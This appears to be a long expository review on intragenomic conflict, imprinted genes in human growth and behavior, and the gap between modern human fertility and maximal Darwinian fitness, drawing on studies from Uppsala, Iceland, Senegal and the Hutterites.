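| Robertsonian fusions | Up to 0.05% | Every carrier loses half of his or her children |
| Competition to enter the egg | Up to about 6% | It causes one lost embryo, and a two-month delay, for every birth |
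| Rare sex-ratio drivers | Near zero | They do not reduce the father's fertility |
| New transposable-element insertions | About 0.1%, at most 5% | Only those in exons are harmful; for the maximum, all are |
| Leber's disease | About 0.006% | No male carrier has children |

The maximum values add up to about 12 percent, nearly all of it from lost embryos and insertions. The insertion maximum is very unlikely because selection acts only weakly on most insertions, and the embryo figure depends on a mechanism that researchers have not yet measured in women. Only the 0.1 percent for exon insertions is an estimate of a loss that certainly occurs, rather than an upper limit.

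### Distorters that everyone carries

All the tests for biased transmission need a parent with two different copies of a gene. Once a distorter has replaced every alternative, a genome scan will therefore find perfect Mendelian transmission. Heritability also fails to reflect the effects of genes that everyone shares. The number of eyes people have is barely heritable, even though genes build the eyes, because almost everyone has the same number.

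A distorter could pass through the detectable stage quickly. Suppose that men with one copy passed it to 58 percent of their children, women with one copy passed it to half of theirs, and it did not reduce survival or fertility. It would rise from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to 99 percent in about 170 generations, or roughly 4,300 years. Its frequency would be between 5 and 95 percent for only about 1,800 of those years. A distorter that reduced its carriers' survival or fertility would spread more slowly, but a sample of living people would still probably miss most distorters that had ever spread.

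Crosses between species can expose old distorters. The nearest human equivalent is mating between long-separated populations, such as the ancestors of living people and Neanderthals. Some long stretches of the modern human genome contain no Neanderthal DNA. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues suggest that distorters may have helped to remove it, but ordinary harmful variants could have left the same gaps. A distorter that spread rapidly would also leave unusually little genetic variation around it, but so would a variant that spread because it was useful.

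Theory puts some limit on the harm a distorter could have done, though the data do not. Under Scott and West's condition, a distorter that acted only in men could have spread only if it reduced its carriers' number of offspring by less than a third, even if it was passed to all of a man's children. Several distorters in succession could have caused a larger total reduction, and suppressors may since have undone some of the harm. Any remaining harm from a universal distorter would affect a couple with one child as well as their great-grandparents with eight, so it could explain the difference between them only if the distorter had a different effect under modern conditions.

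## Imprinted genes in human growth, puberty and behavior

If conflict among genes affects what people want, it most likely does so through imprinted genes, because many of them are active in the brain. Humans have about 200 imprinted genes, less than 1 percent of all their genes, in clusters across 40 regions of the genome, according to *Genetics and Epigenetics of Human Pubertal Timing*, a 2025 review. Spurrett notes that the two largest groups of known imprinted genes affect fetal growth and brain development. Conflict also has more scope in behavior than in fetal growth, because a fetus can take extra nutrients from its mother's body only until birth, while a person can help or burden relatives for a lifetime.

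### Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes

Some genes on one stretch of chromosome 15 are active only when inherited from the father, and others only when inherited from the mother. A child without the father's active genes has Prader-Willi syndrome, and a child without the mother's has Angelman syndrome. The usual cause is a deletion from one parent's copy of the chromosome, but a child can also inherit both copies from the same parent, or a copy with the wrong imprinting marks. Each syndrome occurs in roughly one in 10,000 to 30,000 births.

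| | Prader-Willi: father's contribution missing | Angelman: mother's contribution missing |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | Low | Tends to be higher |
| Feeding | Weak suckling, then overeating and obesity after weaning | Often poor in infancy as well |
| Sleep | Infants sleep a great deal | Infants wake often at night |
| Sociability and activity | Weak cry, low activity | Very frequent smiling and laughter, hyperactivity |

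Much of this fits the kinship theory, under which patrigenes gain more than matrigenes when a child makes heavy demands on its mother. Infants with Prader-Willi syndrome lack patrigene activity in this region, and they cry weakly, suckle poorly and seldom wake. Infants with Angelman syndrome wake their parents often, and their smiling might also attract attention.

Feeding fits the theory less well. Children with Prader-Willi syndrome become insatiable after weaning, which looks like more demand on the mother, when the theory predicts less. Haig has suggested that a child who eats solid food needs less milk, so a large appetite at that age may spare the mother. That is possible, but doctors already knew about the symptom, so it is not a successful prediction. Many infants with Angelman syndrome feed poorly, which also doesn't fit, because the theory predicts that they would demand more.

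Both syndromes cause intellectual disability, and Angelman syndrome often causes seizures, which can disturb sleep. A missing gene can therefore impair sleep or suckling even if intragenomic conflict never shaped either trait. The syndromes are also too rare to reduce average fitness much. If each occurred in one birth in 10,000 and nobody with either had children, average fitness would fall by 0.02 percent.

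### Night waking and the next birth

Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, uses the contrast in sleep to support a hypothesis about healthy infants. Nicholas Blurton Jones and da Costa had proposed that infants evolved to wake and nurse at night because frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of ovulation after a birth and so postpones the arrival of a younger sibling. On their hypothesis, infants who woke their mothers left more descendants, though the infants did not intend to delay a sibling.

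The benefit of delaying a sibling's birth could be large. In rural Senegal, 16 percent of children died in their second year if a sibling was born during that year, compared with 4 percent otherwise. Some of the difference may have other causes, since families with closely spaced births may also be poorer or less healthy.

Haig's analysis starts from Trivers's theory of conflict between parents and offspring. B is the infant's benefit from a delay, and C is the cost to the mother's other offspring. A gene in the mother is equally likely to be in any of her children, so it gains when B > C. A gene in the infant gains when B > rC, where r is its relatedness to those other offspring. For matrigenes r is 0.5, and for patrigenes it is lower if the mother may have later children with another man.

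The Senegalese figures can illustrate this. Suppose that avoiding an early sibling itself raises the infant's chance of survival by 12 percentage points, and that later siblings have an 80 percent chance of having the same father, so r is 0.4 for patrigenes. Suppose also that the mother has one fewer surviving child for every 36 months of delay.

| Genes | Largest cost at which they still gain, in surviving children | Longest delay worth that cost |
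|---|---|---|
| The mother's | 0.12 | 4.3 months |
| The infant's matrigenes | 0.24 | 8.6 months |
| The infant's unimprinted genes | 0.27 | 9.6 months |
| The infant's patrigenes | 0.30 | 10.8 months |

The birth intervals favored by the infant's matrigenes and patrigenes differ by about two months, while those favored by the mother's genes and the infant's unimprinted genes differ by more than five. Most of the conflict over birth spacing is therefore between mother and infant rather than within the infant's genome. If a woman had six children and the difference of about two months recurred after each of the first five births, the total would be 11 months, or about 0.3 of a child.

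Haig also cites evidence from ordinary infants. Their sleep becomes more broken after about six months, when many nursing mothers would otherwise become fertile again, and later settles. Breastfed infants wake more than bottle-fed ones, including in Thailand, where infants usually sleep beside their parents. This may be because formula takes longer to digest, but breastfed infants who are not nursed at night also sleep longer than those who are.

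*Breastfeeding and Maternal Perceptions of Infant Sleep, Settle and Cry Patterns* (2022) cites a systematic review that found inconsistent evidence on whether breastfed and bottle-fed infants differ in night waking. Even a reliable difference would not be evidence of imprinting, because all of an infant's genes might benefit from a delay. Only the evidence from the two syndromes links night waking to a conflict between matrigenes and patrigenes.

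Other researchers disagreed about how much the hypothesis explains. Hinde (2014), in *Essential tensions in infant rearing*, welcomed it as an extension of Trivers's theory. McNamara (2014), in *Comment on David Haig's 'Troubled sleep'*, argued that it should take account of an infant's attachment to its mother, which strongly affects night waking. McKenna (2014), in *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants*, was the most critical. He questioned whether chromosome 15 deletions could establish a conflict over sleep and emphasized the benefits that mother and infant share. Haig replied that he had not meant to suggest that one gene controls infant sleep, and that culture and negotiation between infants and caregivers also shape it.

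To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure whether infants who wake more delay their mothers' next conception, and whether the effect depends on which parent the infants' alleles came from. *Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment* (2021) reports that mothers whose infants woke more often had more symptoms of depression six months after the birth. This fits a conflict between mother and infant, but it would also be expected if losing sleep makes people feel worse.

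An infant's night waking has little influence on when its mother next conceives if she uses modern contraception. Haig notes that the behavior persists even though the selection that favored it has weakened.

### Age at first menstruation

Deletions remove the activity of whole genes, so to find out how much parental origin matters in ordinary people, researchers look for common alleles whose effect depends on which parent passed them on. In *Parent-of-origin-specific allelic associations among 106 genomic loci for age at menarche* (2014), Perry, Day, Elks and some 200 coauthors did this for the age at which girls first menstruate. Using data from up to 182,416 women, they identified 123 variants associated with that age, six of them in imprinted regions.

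The researchers then studied 35,377 women in Iceland, where detailed genealogies allowed them to work out which parent each allele came from. Four of the six variants, in three regions, had effects that depended on parental origin. One is in the region involved in Prader-Willi syndrome and was associated with the age of first menstruation only when it came from the father. Of the 117 variants outside imprinted regions, four also seemed to have effects that depended on parental origin, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

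The effects are small. When inherited from the father, the Prader-Willi variant has about as large an effect as a variant near the gene *LIN28B*, which had the strongest effect in the study. Earlier research estimated the *LIN28B* effect at 0.12 years, or about six weeks, per copy. If a woman had a child every three years throughout her fertile life, starting six weeks earlier would add about 0.04 of a child.

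*Genes underlying delayed puberty* reports that in a study of about 370,000 women, the effects of 389 variants on age at first menstruation ranged from one week to five months per copy. The study also found rare variants near two imprinted genes, *MKRN3* and *DLK1*, that had large effects when inherited from the father. But imprinted genes are a small part of the genetics of puberty. *Understanding the genetic complexity of puberty timing across the allele frequency spectrum* (2024) identifies 1,080 signals across the genome, which together explain only 11 percent of the variation in age at first menstruation.

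It is also unclear whether each parent's genes hasten or delay puberty. Children who inherit a broken copy of *MKRN3*, a gene in the Prader-Willi region, from their father can enter puberty very early, so the working gene must normally delay it. All four reported patients with a broken paternal copy of a neighboring gene, *MAGEL2*, had delayed puberty or underactive sex glands. Both genes are active only when inherited from the father, yet losing them has opposite effects. If selection favored the same shift in the timing of puberty for all patrigenes, one would expect their effects to be more consistent.

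### Height, body fat and diabetes

In *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*, Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025) examined many more traits. Most people in large genetic databases have no parents in the same database, so the researchers used other relatives. For example, if a man shares part of his X chromosome with a cousin, the cousin is probably on his mother's side, and any other DNA the two share probably came from her. By this and similar methods, the researchers determined the parental origin of alleles in 109,385 British people with about 98 percent accuracy. They checked the results with Estonian and Norwegian data.

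Hofmeister and colleagues tested 59 traits, including height, body fat and substances in the blood. They found 27 associations, in and around imprinted regions, in which an allele's effect depended on which parent it came from. In 19 of these, the allele raised the trait when it came from one parent and lowered it when it came from the other. Each of the 19 involved a different trait, so almost a third of the traits showed opposing effects. But many of these traits overlap, such as the percentage of fat in the arms, legs and trunk, and the researchers count only seven independent cases. Eleven of the 27 associations passed their strictest statistical threshold, and eight of those had opposing effects.

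The table converts four of the eight into more familiar units. The height figures assume a standard deviation of 6.5 to 9 centimeters, depending on whether men and women are measured separately or together. The other rows assume a person who starts with a 10 percent risk of diabetes or the average level of the trait.

| Trait | One copy of the allele from the father | One copy of the same allele from the mother |
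|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 to 5 mm shorter | 2 to 3 mm taller |
| Type 2 diabetes | Risk rises from 10% to 11.2% | Risk falls from 10% to 9.2% |
| Triglycerides, a fat in the blood | Moves from the 50th to the 49th percentile | Moves from the 50th to the 51st percentile |
| Percentage of fat in the arms | Moves from the 50th to the 51st percentile | Moves from the 50th to the 48th percentile |

The height variant can explain at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in height, however common it is. A different variant in a neighboring region had the largest effect on height, reducing it by roughly 12 to 16 millimeters when inherited from the mother. For most traits, accounting for which parent a variant came from explained little additional variation.

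Most of the results that the researchers could retest were replicated. In Estonia, 10 of 14 were. In Norwegian children, the variant with opposite effects on height was already associated with length in infancy. The researchers also ruled out that the mothers' own genes had produced this effect by changing how they cared for their children. But none of eight previously reported effects on birth weight reappeared in the British data.

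Hofmeister and colleagues interpret the opposing effects as support for a conflict between the parents' genes over growth and resources. All 19 involved growth or metabolism, as that theory predicts, although the researchers had deliberately included many such traits. The opposing signs are weaker evidence than they seem. At the height variant, one allele reduces height when it comes from the father, so the other allele increases it. This shows that parental origin matters at this variant, but not that patrigenes in general make people taller.

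The triglyceride result suggests how such a pattern can arise. The variant affects the activity of two neighboring genes: *MEST*, which is active only when inherited from the father, and *KLF14*, which is active only when inherited from the mother. If both genes influence triglycerides, the same allele could raise the level through one gene and lower it through the other. Hofmeister and colleagues call this a "rather indirect antagonism". The pattern could occur even if triglycerides had never been a source of conflict.

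### Autism and psychosis

None of the 59 traits was a behavior. In 2008, Bernard Crespi and Christopher Badcock made the best-known attempt to extend the theory to the human mind. They proposed that matrigenes favor understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, while patrigenes favor understanding how physical things work. In their account, the two are balanced in a typical brain. Too much influence from patrigenes produces autism, and too much from matrigenes produces psychosis, in which people may see hidden intentions everywhere.

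Because patrigenes should also favor growth in the womb, the proposal implies that large babies have a higher risk of autism and small babies a higher risk of schizophrenia. Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and a colleague tested this with Danish health records. According to Yale Scientific's *A Genetic Conflict of Interest* (2014), they studied 1.75 million people born between 1978 and 2009 and found both patterns, along with a lower risk of schizophrenia in larger babies and of autism in smaller ones.

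In Asian Scientist's *Size At Birth Affects Risk Of Mental Health Conditions*, Byars says that a baby 54 centimeters long had a 20 percent higher risk of autism than one of the average length, 52 centimeters. If one in 100 babies of average length developed autism, 1.2 in 100 of the longer babies would. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the effects "tiny" but probably real, and the evolutionary explanation plausible but not definitive.

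The study used birth size as a stand-in for the balance between the parents' genes and did not measure the activity of any imprinted gene. Many other things affect birth size, including the mother's diet and diabetes, and some of them might affect the brain directly. The earlier birth-weight results did not reappear in the British data, which makes it harder to assume that ordinary differences in birth size reflect imprinting.

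Genetic evidence that autism and schizophrenia are opposites is mixed. *Diametrical diseases reflect evolutionary-genetic tradeoffs*, a 2015 review, cites a region of chromosome 22 where a deletion greatly increases the risk of schizophrenia, while an extra copy protects against it and increases the risk of autism. This supports the idea that the conditions are opposites, but not that conflict between the parents' genes made them so, because the region is not known to be imprinted. *Prioritization of potential causative genes for schizophrenia in placenta* (2023) compares how gene activity in the placenta relates to each condition and finds a weakly positive correlation (0.11), whereas it should be negative if the conditions were opposites there.

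Patients with changes to chromosome 15 provide a more direct test. Psychosis is more common in people with Prader-Willi syndrome who have two maternal copies of the chromosome than in those with a paternal deletion, as Crespi and Badcock would predict. But autism can result from a broken paternal copy of *MAGEL2*, which removes a patrigene's activity, or from an extra maternal copy of the whole region. The simple version of their proposal predicts the opposite in both cases.

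### From divided genes to a divided self

The idea that conflict among genes underlies inner conflict would apply to everyone, not only to patients. Hamilton wrote in 1987 that we are "not even in principle the consistent wholes" that some philosophers would like us to be, and that knowing this might be some comfort when we face agonizing decisions. Trivers has said that people "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

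Haig's 2006 version starts from the fact that some decisions take effort. This is puzzling because a computer built to maximize fitness would simply calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. Haig allows that some inner conflict may be an illusion and some may result from limits on how well selection can design a brain. He suggests that the rest may be real conflict over ends between parts of the mind that serve different genes.

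Spurrett examines two conclusions that people might draw from this. One is that conflict among genes makes behavior inconsistent. He replies with the example of a crying baby. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patrigenes would gain most from two hours of crying a day and matrigenes from one, and that the baby cries for an hour and a half. That may be more or less than is best for the genome as a whole, but the baby's tendency to cry is as definite as its weight. Spurrett argues that Haig conflates two meanings of inconsistency, because behavior can conflict with the interests of the whole genome and still be consistent with itself.

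This shows that genetic conflict need not make people inconsistent, though it could do so as a side effect. In *Troubled sleep*, Haig suggests that selection for different amounts of waking has left infants with disorderly sleep, which he compares to a building that a committee built from contradictory plans. An arms race that made gene activity in the brain more erratic might likewise make behavior less stable, but researchers have not shown that this happens in people.

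The other conclusion, which Spurrett finds implausible, is that the brain contains rival agents, each pursuing the interests of one parent's genes. If a brain weighs all its options in a single system, an imprinted gene can add, remove, strengthen or weaken a preference, but this changes the person's preferences without creating a second agent. Even if the brain has two systems, their interests need not be opposed. The skin has separate sensors for heat and cold, but both help keep the body at the right temperature. Many psychologists think that people have one system for habits and another for planning, and these can likewise prompt different actions while serving the same ends.

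Spurrett leaves room for a weaker claim, that imprinted genes might change the balance between existing brain systems even though they probably could not build a new one to represent them. Haig speculates, for example, that matrigenes strengthen "reason" through the cortex and patrigenes strengthen "passion" through the hypothalamus, as the distribution of cells in the mouse chimeras might suggest. This requires that imprinted genes can alter the relative growth of the two regions, and that one parent's genes benefit when one region has more control over behavior. The mouse experiments support the first condition, but the second still lacks good evidence. If both held, each region would be what Spurrett calls a proxy for one set of genes, even though it had evolved for other reasons and still served the whole body.

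For the fitness gap, whether genetic conflict shifts people's preferences matters more than whether those preferences are inconsistent. A woman who has never doubted that she wants only one child may still be far from maximizing her fitness. Spurrett accepts that genetic conflict can move behavior away from what would best serve the genome as a whole, but he does not say in his argument how far.

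### Patients and ordinary people

Variation in the region around the growth gene *IGF2* affects height in both patients and healthy people, so the effects can be compared directly. Many people with Silver-Russell syndrome, a rare growth disorder, have an imprinting fault that reduces the output of their father's copy of *IGF2*. Without treatment, their adult height is typically about 20 centimeters below average. A common variant in the same region has opposite effects depending on which parent it is inherited from, but it changes height by half a centimeter at most, about one-fortieth as much.

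Variation in this region therefore hardly affects most people's height, even though losing one parent's contribution to it can cause severe growth failure. Like the gene deletions in mice, the syndrome is a poor guide to how far a healthy body is from the individual optimum.

The population studies, like the searches for distorters, would not detect a shift that everyone shares. Such a shift could be larger than the effect of any one variant, but the loudest-voice principle limits it to the distance between the matrigenes' and patrigenes' optima. In the example based on the Senegalese figures, where one later sibling in five has a different father, the optimal birth spacings for the two sets of genes differed by about two months.

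In ordinary people, the measured effects of parental origin amount to millimeters of height, weeks in the timing of puberty and a percentage point or two in the risk of diabetes. There is no comparable measurement for motives. The theory gives little reason to expect a large effect on how many children people want, since matrigenes and patrigenes are equally related to a person's own children. Researchers could check this by applying Hofmeister and colleagues' method to the UK Biobank, which records how many children its participants have had. The method could show whether any allele leads to larger families when it comes from one parent and smaller families when it comes from the other.

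## How far human reproduction falls short of maximizing fitness

People who have few children may still be maximizing their fitness, because children from small families may do better than children from large ones. Parents have only so much food, time and money, and each new child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the quantity–quality trade-off, where "quality" means a child's ability to survive and reproduce. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, describes a "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that always reproduces at the maximum rate, and points out that it would not succeed in the real world.

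Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002) that birds in variable conditions adjust the number of eggs they lay in ways that tend to maximize the number of surviving young they produce over their lives.

To apply the same test to people, we have to count later descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents who have three children can give each a good start, and each child has three children in turn. Parents who have six can do less for each, and each child has only one child. The parents of three then have nine grandchildren and the parents of six have only six, so stopping at three is better for the parents' fitness.

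For the couple with one child, however, the trade-off would have to be very steep. If they had six children instead, and those children later had an average of 1.8 each, they would have about 11 grandchildren. Their only child would need to have 11 children to match that.

The benefit might also take several generations to appear. Theoretical models show that if parents concentrate their wealth on one heir, and the heir does the same, their line can eventually outgrow the lines of poorer cousins with larger families. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of low fertility were theoretical and did not examine what people actually did. Testing the idea requires records of at least three generations.

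### Grandchildren in Albuquerque, great-grandchildren in Uppsala

Between 1990 and 1993, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues surveyed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to Kaplan and Lancaster's (2003) summary of the 1995 results, men with more than 12 children had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. If small families were best for fitness, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. Children from large families had less education and earned less, but this did not reduce the number of children they had. In 2001, Ulrich Mueller reported similar results from several datasets in Europe and the United States.

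Two generations of descendants may be too few to show the benefits of inherited wealth. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, therefore followed a Swedish population for longer, starting with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Hospital records and the 1930 census provided the size of each person's childhood family, and a national register listed their descendants up to the end of 2009. By then, nearly all of their children and grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born.

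Growing up in a small family helped people socially. After the researchers adjusted for the parents' social position, people from families of one or two children scored 0.33 standard deviations higher at school than people from families of seven or more, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. People from small families were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Their children and grandchildren kept some of these advantages, which were greatest in families that were already well off.

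The social advantages of small families did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families were more likely to die, which offset part of the benefit of having more of them. But in later generations, the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry than those of large families, and they did not have more children.

To combine the generations, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness as

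F = Σᵢ rᵢvᵢ

where *i* runs over all of the person's living descendants, v is the number of further children that the descendant could expect to have, and r is the person's relatedness to that descendant. A granddaughter who could expect two more children, for example, would add ¼ × 2 = ½.

Estimated fitness (F) rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children over the whole range, for people from families of both high and low social position. If a moderate family size were best, F would have risen and then fallen. The line must start at zero because someone without children has no descendants, so F was roughly proportional to the number of children. The average number of children was 1.7, so people with six had roughly 3.5 times the average estimated fitness.

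In the same data, people who grew up in families of seven or more children had slightly higher estimated fitness (by 0.12 standard deviations) than those from families of one or two, the opposite of what we would expect if large families harmed their children's reproduction.

Researchers often know only how many children people had, so it matters how well that number predicts long-term fitness. In Uppsala, the number of children explained 71 percent of the variation in estimated long-term fitness, and the number of grandchildren explained 94 percent. The number of great-grandchildren explained only 53 percent, because many had not yet been born. Poorer families had children earlier, so by 2009 they had more great-grandchildren, even though they did not have more descendants in the completed generations.

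Neither study could assign family sizes at random. Parents who have six children may be healthier than other parents or have more help, and they may pass on a liking for large families. Any of these could hide a disadvantage of having many children. Twins provide a partial check because they give parents a child they did not plan. In a 2005 study of twin births in Norwegian records, Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes found that family size had almost no effect on children's education once they accounted for birth order. They measured education rather than fitness, but the result makes it less likely that a large hidden disadvantage cancels the benefit of extra children.

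### Families without modern contraception

Where many children die, having more births can, past a certain number, lead to fewer surviving children. Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie found this in 2002 among the Dogon, a farming people in Mali. They estimated that a woman had the most surviving children, 4.1, if she gave birth 10.5 times, and fewer if she gave birth more often than that.

Most Dogon women were close to this optimum. Eighty-three percent had between seven and 13 births, a range in which the predicted number of surviving children was at least 3.4, no more than about 17 percent below the maximum.

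In Finland, the trade-off depended on wealth. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using registers that clergymen kept by law. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to the mother's fitness, because a smaller share of her children survived to have children themselves. Among landowners, extra births did not bring diminishing returns. Some of the additional children did not survive to have children, but those who did had larger families.

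Other researchers have rarely found a family size beyond which fitness falls. Stevenson, Everson and Grimes, in *Reproductive Measures, Fitness, and Migrating Mennonites*, counted only two studies that had demonstrated one. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado looked for one among the Ache, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, but found none.

In 2012, David Lawson, Alexandra Alvergne and Mhairi Gibson made the largest comparison, combining surveys from 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They too found that women had considerably fewer children than would have maximized the number who survived. Children with more siblings were less likely to survive, but this effect was too weak to explain why families were not larger. The researchers concluded that large families must have other disadvantages that the surveys did not measure.

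That conclusion is plausible. Repeated pregnancies can damage a mother's health, and a surviving son may be unable to marry if he inherits too little land or livestock. But a researcher who assumes that people maximize fitness could explain any shortfall by assuming that larger families have some unmeasured drawback. So the African surveys don't show whether families there were close to the best size or well below it.

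The social setting may also change which disadvantages of a large family matter. According to the review *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, the best evidence of competition among siblings in developing populations comes from cities and places with more developed economies. Children there do less productive work, have fewer relatives to help raise them, and need long schooling to get good jobs. The Uppsala data suggest that this kind of competition greatly affects income and education but has little effect on the number of descendants.

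### How many children people have now

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates that the world's fertility rate was 2.25 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. In India, the most populous country, the rate has fallen to 1.9, according to Eastern Mirror's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself when mortality is low.

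The UN figure may already be too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility is below replacement. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does.

Women can have far more children than this. The usual benchmark is the Hutterites, a communal religious group in North America that rejected birth control. In the mid-twentieth century, married Hutterite women had given birth about ten times on average by the end of their fertile years. According to Kaplan and Lancaster, high-status women in premodern Europe came close to one birth a year because they gave their babies to wet nurses and so became fertile again sooner. The average across populations that do not deliberately limit births is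 lower, about six, because women marry later, breastfeed for longer or have less to eat.

The Hutterites had very large families, and their children survived and had large families in turn. The group grew from about 440 people in 1880 to more than 8,500 in 1950. This shows that parents can raise very large families for several generations without ruining their descendants' reproduction. But Hutterite colonies share property and work, so parents get help raising a tenth child that a couple in a city apartment could not expect.

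Contraception accounts directly for much of the difference between these numbers. The UN estimated in 2022 that about 65 percent of married or cohabiting women of reproductive age use contraception. Many use it to space births or delay the first one, so this is not the share of women who want no more children.

In 2023, the Pew Research Center surveyed 770 Americans under 50 who had no children and did not expect to have any. Fifty-seven percent said a major reason was that they just didn't want children, and 44 percent said they wanted to focus on other things, such as their career or interests. Thirty-six percent said they could not afford a child.

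Money mattered more in a survey of more than 14,000 people in 14 countries that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025. When asked what had kept them, or might keep them, from having as many children as they wanted, 39 percent cited financial limits, the most common answer. The two surveys are compatible because the UN survey included many people who wanted more children, while the other covered people who did not expect any.

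Low fertility is partly involuntary. Kaplan and colleagues argue that people who spend years on education and on finding a suitable partner often start too late to have all the children they want. But people in rich countries typically say two or three children would be ideal. Even if they all had that many, they would have far fewer than the Hutterites.

### The sperm bank

Sperm donation makes the gap between men's motives and fitness especially clear. A donor can have many children without paying to raise any of them. In Britain, clinics may use one man's sperm to create up to ten families. If each had 1.5 children, the donor would have 15, roughly nine times the average number in the Uppsala cohort.

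A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would try hard to become a sperm donor, yet few men apply. In 2023, Allan Pacey and colleagues reported the outcomes of 11,712 applicants to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States. Fewer than 4 percent completed the process and had samples released for use. The bank rejected many applicants for medical reasons, but more than half of all applicants withdrew or stopped responding.

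Some men donate sperm on a very large scale. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch donor, had fathered at least 550 children by 2023, when a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating to new parents. But men as a group could not greatly increase their number of descendants this way, because each child has only one father and relatively few women want donor sperm. Sperm donation is therefore evidence about what men want, but a poor basis for estimating how much fitness the average man loses.

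### Status and the number of children

In nonindustrial societies, status brings men more descendants, although the introduction gave the pursuit of status as a second example of behavior that does not increase fitness. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of 33 such societies. The studies measured status by physical strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success in several ways, including the number of wives and of surviving children.

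The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, which means that status accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success. A man at the 84th percentile of status would be at about the 58th percentile of reproductive success on average. The comparable correlation for males of other primate species was 0.80.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected that status might matter less to men's reproductive success among foragers, who tend to be more equal than farmers and herders, but they found no significant difference. A separate comparison of 90 populations, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, fits this result. Polygyny was the norm in only 8 percent of the foraging societies and in half of the herding societies, but inequality among men in reproductive success varied little between ways of life. Men could therefore have gained descendants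 from high status long before anyone owned cattle or land.

In 1986, the demographer Daniel Vining argued that this relationship had broken down in modern societies. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), Vining observed that high-status families did not use their greater resources to have more children, and presented this as a challenge to evolutionary accounts of human behavior. Kaplan and Lancaster likewise report that studies of modern populations found either no relationship or a negative one.

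Later work has made the picture more complicated, largely because men and women differ:

| Population | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| United States, people aged 14 to 22 in 1979 | Higher income and greater wealth go with more children | Higher income tends to go with fewer children, but greater wealth often goes with more |
| Sweden, born 1940 to 1970 | Higher lifetime income goes with more children | The relationship changed from negative to positive in later generations |
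| Chile | Not studied | Higher social position goes with fewer children |

*The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* reports the American results, and *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports the Chilean ones. Martin Kolk published the Swedish results in 2022. In the older Uppsala cohort, too, sons of high-status parents had more children than other men, mainly because men from poorer families were more likely to be childless.

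Education is more consistently linked with small families, at least among women. Kaplan and Lancaster report that among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, compared with 1.95 for those with a bachelor's degree and 1.43 for those with a graduate degree. Almost all the difference came from later marriage and a longer wait between marriage and the first birth.

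These findings weaken the claim that status no longer brings any extra descendants. For many men it still brings some, partly because women are less likely to marry men with low incomes. But a positive correlation doesn't show that rich men are close to maximizing their fitness. A millionaire with three children has more offspring than the average man, but he could probably afford to raise ten.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Fathers may work longer hours because they have children to support, and a man's health could affect both his income and his chance of finding a partner.

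### Selection against variants linked to education

If people with more education have fewer children, and genes affect how long people stay in school, alleles associated with more schooling should be getting rarer. Augustine Kong and colleagues tested this in Iceland in 2017. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants associated with education. Among 109,120 Icelanders, those with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The effect was stronger in women, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how much education people had received.

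In a larger group of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, the score would take about 1,000 years to fall by one standard deviation. Kong and colleagues suggested that the true genetic change could be two or three times as fast, because the score captured only some of the relevant variants.

In 2016, Jonathan Beauchamp had found a similar effect in older Americans. He estimated that selection was reducing average education by about a month and a half per generation, which is tiny compared with the years of schooling people gained over the same period for other reasons.

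These studies show that selection is still acting on traits that affect family size, but they provide little evidence about the size of the fitness gap. Like the searches for distorters, they would miss the effects of alleles that everyone carries, and those effects might include a preference for small families. The studies also cannot establish what the variants do. An allele might reduce the number of children people have by making them more patient or more interested in books, and the score would count both effects as education.

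### Putting a number on the gap

No study has established how many children would maximize people's fitness in a modern population. The straight line in the Uppsala data shows only that the number is far above the average number people have.

The table gives the gap as a percentage of the fitness that people could have achieved, under three assumptions about that maximum. Ten children is the Hutterite average. Six is the average in populations that do not limit births, and the number that the couple in the opening example could raise. Four is a more cautious assumption, which could represent parents who can raise only four children, or parents who can raise six but whose children each have a third fewer descendants as a result.

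| Number of children | Equivalent of four possible | Six possible | Ten possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the couple in the example) | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 1.7 (the Uppsala cohort) | 58% | 72% | 83% |
| 2.25 (the world in 2024) | 44% | 63% | 78% |

In low-fertility countries, the gap is therefore roughly 60 to 85 percent. The world average is harder to interpret because it includes many women in poverty, who may be less able to raise more children.

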